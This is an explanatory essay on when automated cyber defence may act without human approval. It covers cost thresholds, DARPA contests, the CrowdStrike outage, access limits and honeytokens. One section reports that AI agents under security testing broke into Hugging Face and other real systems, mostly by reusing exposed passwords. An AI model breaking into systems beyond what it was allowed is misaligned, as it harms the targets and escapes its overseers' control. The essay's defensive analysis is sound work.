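The right-hand side is the confidence the machine needs before it may act alone. The table omits the disruption caused by a justified action because the person would approve the same action later. The rule assumes the person judges correctly. If tired analysts approve nearly everything, waiting for them prevents few mistakes, and the case for waiting weakens.

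When an employee's laptop seems to be contacting an attacker, disconnecting it by mistake costs perhaps $100 in lost work. If the attack is real, disconnecting it immediately instead of half an hour later might avoid an average loss of $20,000, because the attacker cannot use the laptop to reach other computers. Immediate disconnection is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the alert is real exceeds 100 / 20,100, or about 0.5 percent. Even the detector whose alerts are real 1 percent of the time exceeds this threshold, with expected savings of $200 per alert against an expected cost of $99.

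Yet that detector would disconnect about 100 employees by mistake for every real attack. The calculation gives the hundredth mistake the same weight as the first, but staff would probably be demanding exemptions by the hundredth. A company might reasonably set the threshold higher than the formula does, or improve the detector.

Shutting down a hospital's medication records server by mistake could leave doctors unable to check doses and allergies. Suppose the hospital values that harm at $5 million, and shutting the server down 20 minutes earlier in a real attack would avoid a $1 million loss. The machine should then act alone only if the alert is more than 83 percent (5/6) likely to be real. At 60 percent, acting alone has an expected benefit of $600,000 and an expected cost of $2 million, so the machine should wait.

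While a person decides whether to shut the server down, the machine could block the server's connection to the internet. This might stop most of the theft and leave the wards' access intact. If blocking the connection costs $50,000 when wrong and saves $800,000 when right, the threshold falls to 6 percent, so the machine can do it immediately.

The hospital could also get a person to respond faster. If damage grows steadily, cutting the wait from 20 minutes to two reduces the loss the system avoids by acting alone to $100,000, and raises the threshold for an automatic shutdown to 98 percent. But ransomware about to spread to the whole hospital could cause far more than $1 million of damage in 20 minutes. If it would cause $20 million in that time, the threshold for the same server is only 20 percent. The hospital therefore needs different rules for different attacks, and clinicians have to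 help set the values, because security staff cannot judge what an hour without medication records does to patients.

### What automated defence has achieved

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two large public contests in automated defence. In the final of the first, the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines competed without human help. They had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair their own copies and attack their rivals' copies. Installing a repair took the program offline for a round and lost the machine points, so a machine that repaired every suspected flaw could lose to one that left a harmless flaw alone. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and finished last.

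The contest used small programs written for a simplified operating system. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems worked on real open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. They found 54 of these and repaired 43, and found 18 others that the organisers had not planted. A repair took about 45 minutes on average, which is quick for a programmer but longer than the 29 minutes an attacker typically takes to reach a second computer. Automatic repair is therefore most useful before an attack, while an attack in progress calls for a simpler action such as cutting off an account.

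Some commercial products already contain attacks automatically. Microsoft's security software, for example, can disconnect a device or disable an account when several signals together indicate an attack. Microsoft (2025) describes a ransomware attack with potential global impact that was over in under two minutes. This shows that containment can be very fast, but Microsoft chose to publish this success, so it doesn't show how often automatic containment fails or disconnects the wrong machine.

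Britain plans a national cyber defence system called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks in real time, with each organisation controlling its own agents. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes it as a five-year programme, so it is still mostly a plan. A sceptic quoted by SecurityWeek expects old equipment and slow repairs to keep defence below machine speed.

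### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

AI can also help defenders understand an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It was one of several such incidents that summer. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writes that models from four developers reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly using basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

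Hugging Face's defenders used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. At 30 seconds each, a person would need about 142 hours to do the same. Until defenders know what an intruder touched, they cannot be sure which passwords to replace or whether the intruder left a way back in. The AI gave Hugging Face's defenders the part of situation awareness that Knight Capital's staff lacked when they saw their positions growing but did not know why.

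Staff still need to check a reconstruction of this size. If the AI misdescribed 1 percent of the actions, 170 entries would be wrong, and one of them might concern an account that the intruder created for later use. Staff can use the original logs to check only the entries that affect what they delete or reconnect, rather than all 17,000. If the intruder is already out, they also have more time for this than for containment.

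### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows to detect and block attacks. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack methods. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

The file made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was also written for a list of 21 values. Customers could delay new versions of the software, but not these files, which went to everyone at once.

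CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed again whenever they started and could not download a correction, because this kind of rollback needs a working computer. Staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand, so the repair took days.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited half an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99 percent would have gone without the new protection for that half hour. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases of this kind for these files and gave customers more control over them.

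The 19 July outage is strong evidence against sending any automatic action to every computer at once. It is weak evidence against automatically disconnecting a suspicious laptop, because no attack was in progress that day. The decision rule treats each action separately, but one fault in a detector shared by thousands of computers can cause thousands of mistakes at once. Disconnecting one laptop by mistake costs $100, but disconnecting all 5,000 in a company costs far more than $500,000, because nobody is left online to do the others' work or to reconnect them.

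### Should a person have to approve containment?

The argument for removing people from urgent containment is partly that waiting for them takes too long. Help Net Security maintains that a process that runs through a ticket queue and a weekly maintenance window "loses the race every time". In addition, a company can reconnect a laptop in minutes but cannot get stolen data back, so it makes sense to risk more unnecessary disconnections to reduce the risk of theft.

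Heads of security teams have good reasons to hesitate. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little by breaking a victim's server, but a security chief who breaks the company's own server must explain it to the board. Krell adds that an engineer whose automatic change cuts off remote staff may face discipline or a lawsuit. These reasons are self-interested, but they also reflect real harm to customers and colleagues, which an attacker can ignore.

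Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. People have long locked others out of their accounts by deliberately entering wrong passwords. Similarly, an attacker who learns that a hospital shuts down any server showing certain signs can produce those signs to trigger a shutdown. A rule based only on the probability of an attack cannot prevent this, because there really is an attack, even though shutting down the server is the wrong response.

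Much of the disagreement about human approval disappears when people consider specific actions. Few security chiefs would insist on approving the isolation of one laptop at three in the morning, and Krell, who wants less approval for routine actions, would still require it for broad ones. The decision is harder for systems such as the medication server, where either a delay or a mistaken shutdown could hurt people. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell, quoted by ITPro, advises agreeing beforehand who can authorise containment that interrupts such services, and rehearsing the decision with operational managers. Rehearsal could shorten the ten-minute approval step in the response chain, though probably not to 28 seconds.

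### Refusing the request

Eurasia Review's essay argues that the system holding the data should refuse an unauthorised request before anyone has to react. In its example, a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise drawings that belong to a Japanese customer. Overnight, the vendor's account reads thousands of files, as the job requires, and then requests one drawing that belongs to a different customer. A detector for unusual volume would probably miss this. A file service that checks access against the limits of the vendor's job can refuse that request and let the rest of the work continue.

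The service does not have to estimate p, because the request is outside the job whether the vendor made a mistake, lost its password or left an AI agent unsupervised. If the limits are right, a wrong refusal also does little harm, since no legitimate work depends on the drawing.

Setting the right limits is another specification problem. If they are too narrow, the vendor cannot finish the job, and someone will probably widen them in a hurry. The essay suggests testing the limits with harmless records, some inside the vendor's job and some outside it. The company would check that the work gets done and that the service refuses every request outside the job.

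Access rules also cannot stop an intruder who requests only what a stolen account is allowed to have. In the theft Microsoft described, the agent's requests eventually succeeded, so the application's permissions must have covered them. Narrower permissions would have protected any data the application did not need. According to Infobae, Microsoft also recommends managed identities, which let an application sign in without a secret in its code that an agent could find on GitHub.

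A company can slow an intruder down by limiting the rate of requests that its rules have to allow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists eight measures from the NCSC, including limits on how many requests an account may make. If a vault holds 600 secrets and an agent reads one per second, it will have them all in ten minutes, long before the 33-minute response is complete. With a limit of one per minute, it would have 33 by the end of the response. An application that reads two secrets when it starts would take about a minute longer to start.

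The NCSC also recommends honeytokens, which are fake passwords or files placed where no legitimate user would go. An alert from one is therefore much more likely to be real than an ordinary alert. If intruders cause nine in ten such alerts, an alert from a honeytoken on the hospital's medication server would exceed even the 83 percent threshold for an automatic shutdown. An alert that is real 1 percent of the time would not justify blocking the server's internet connection.
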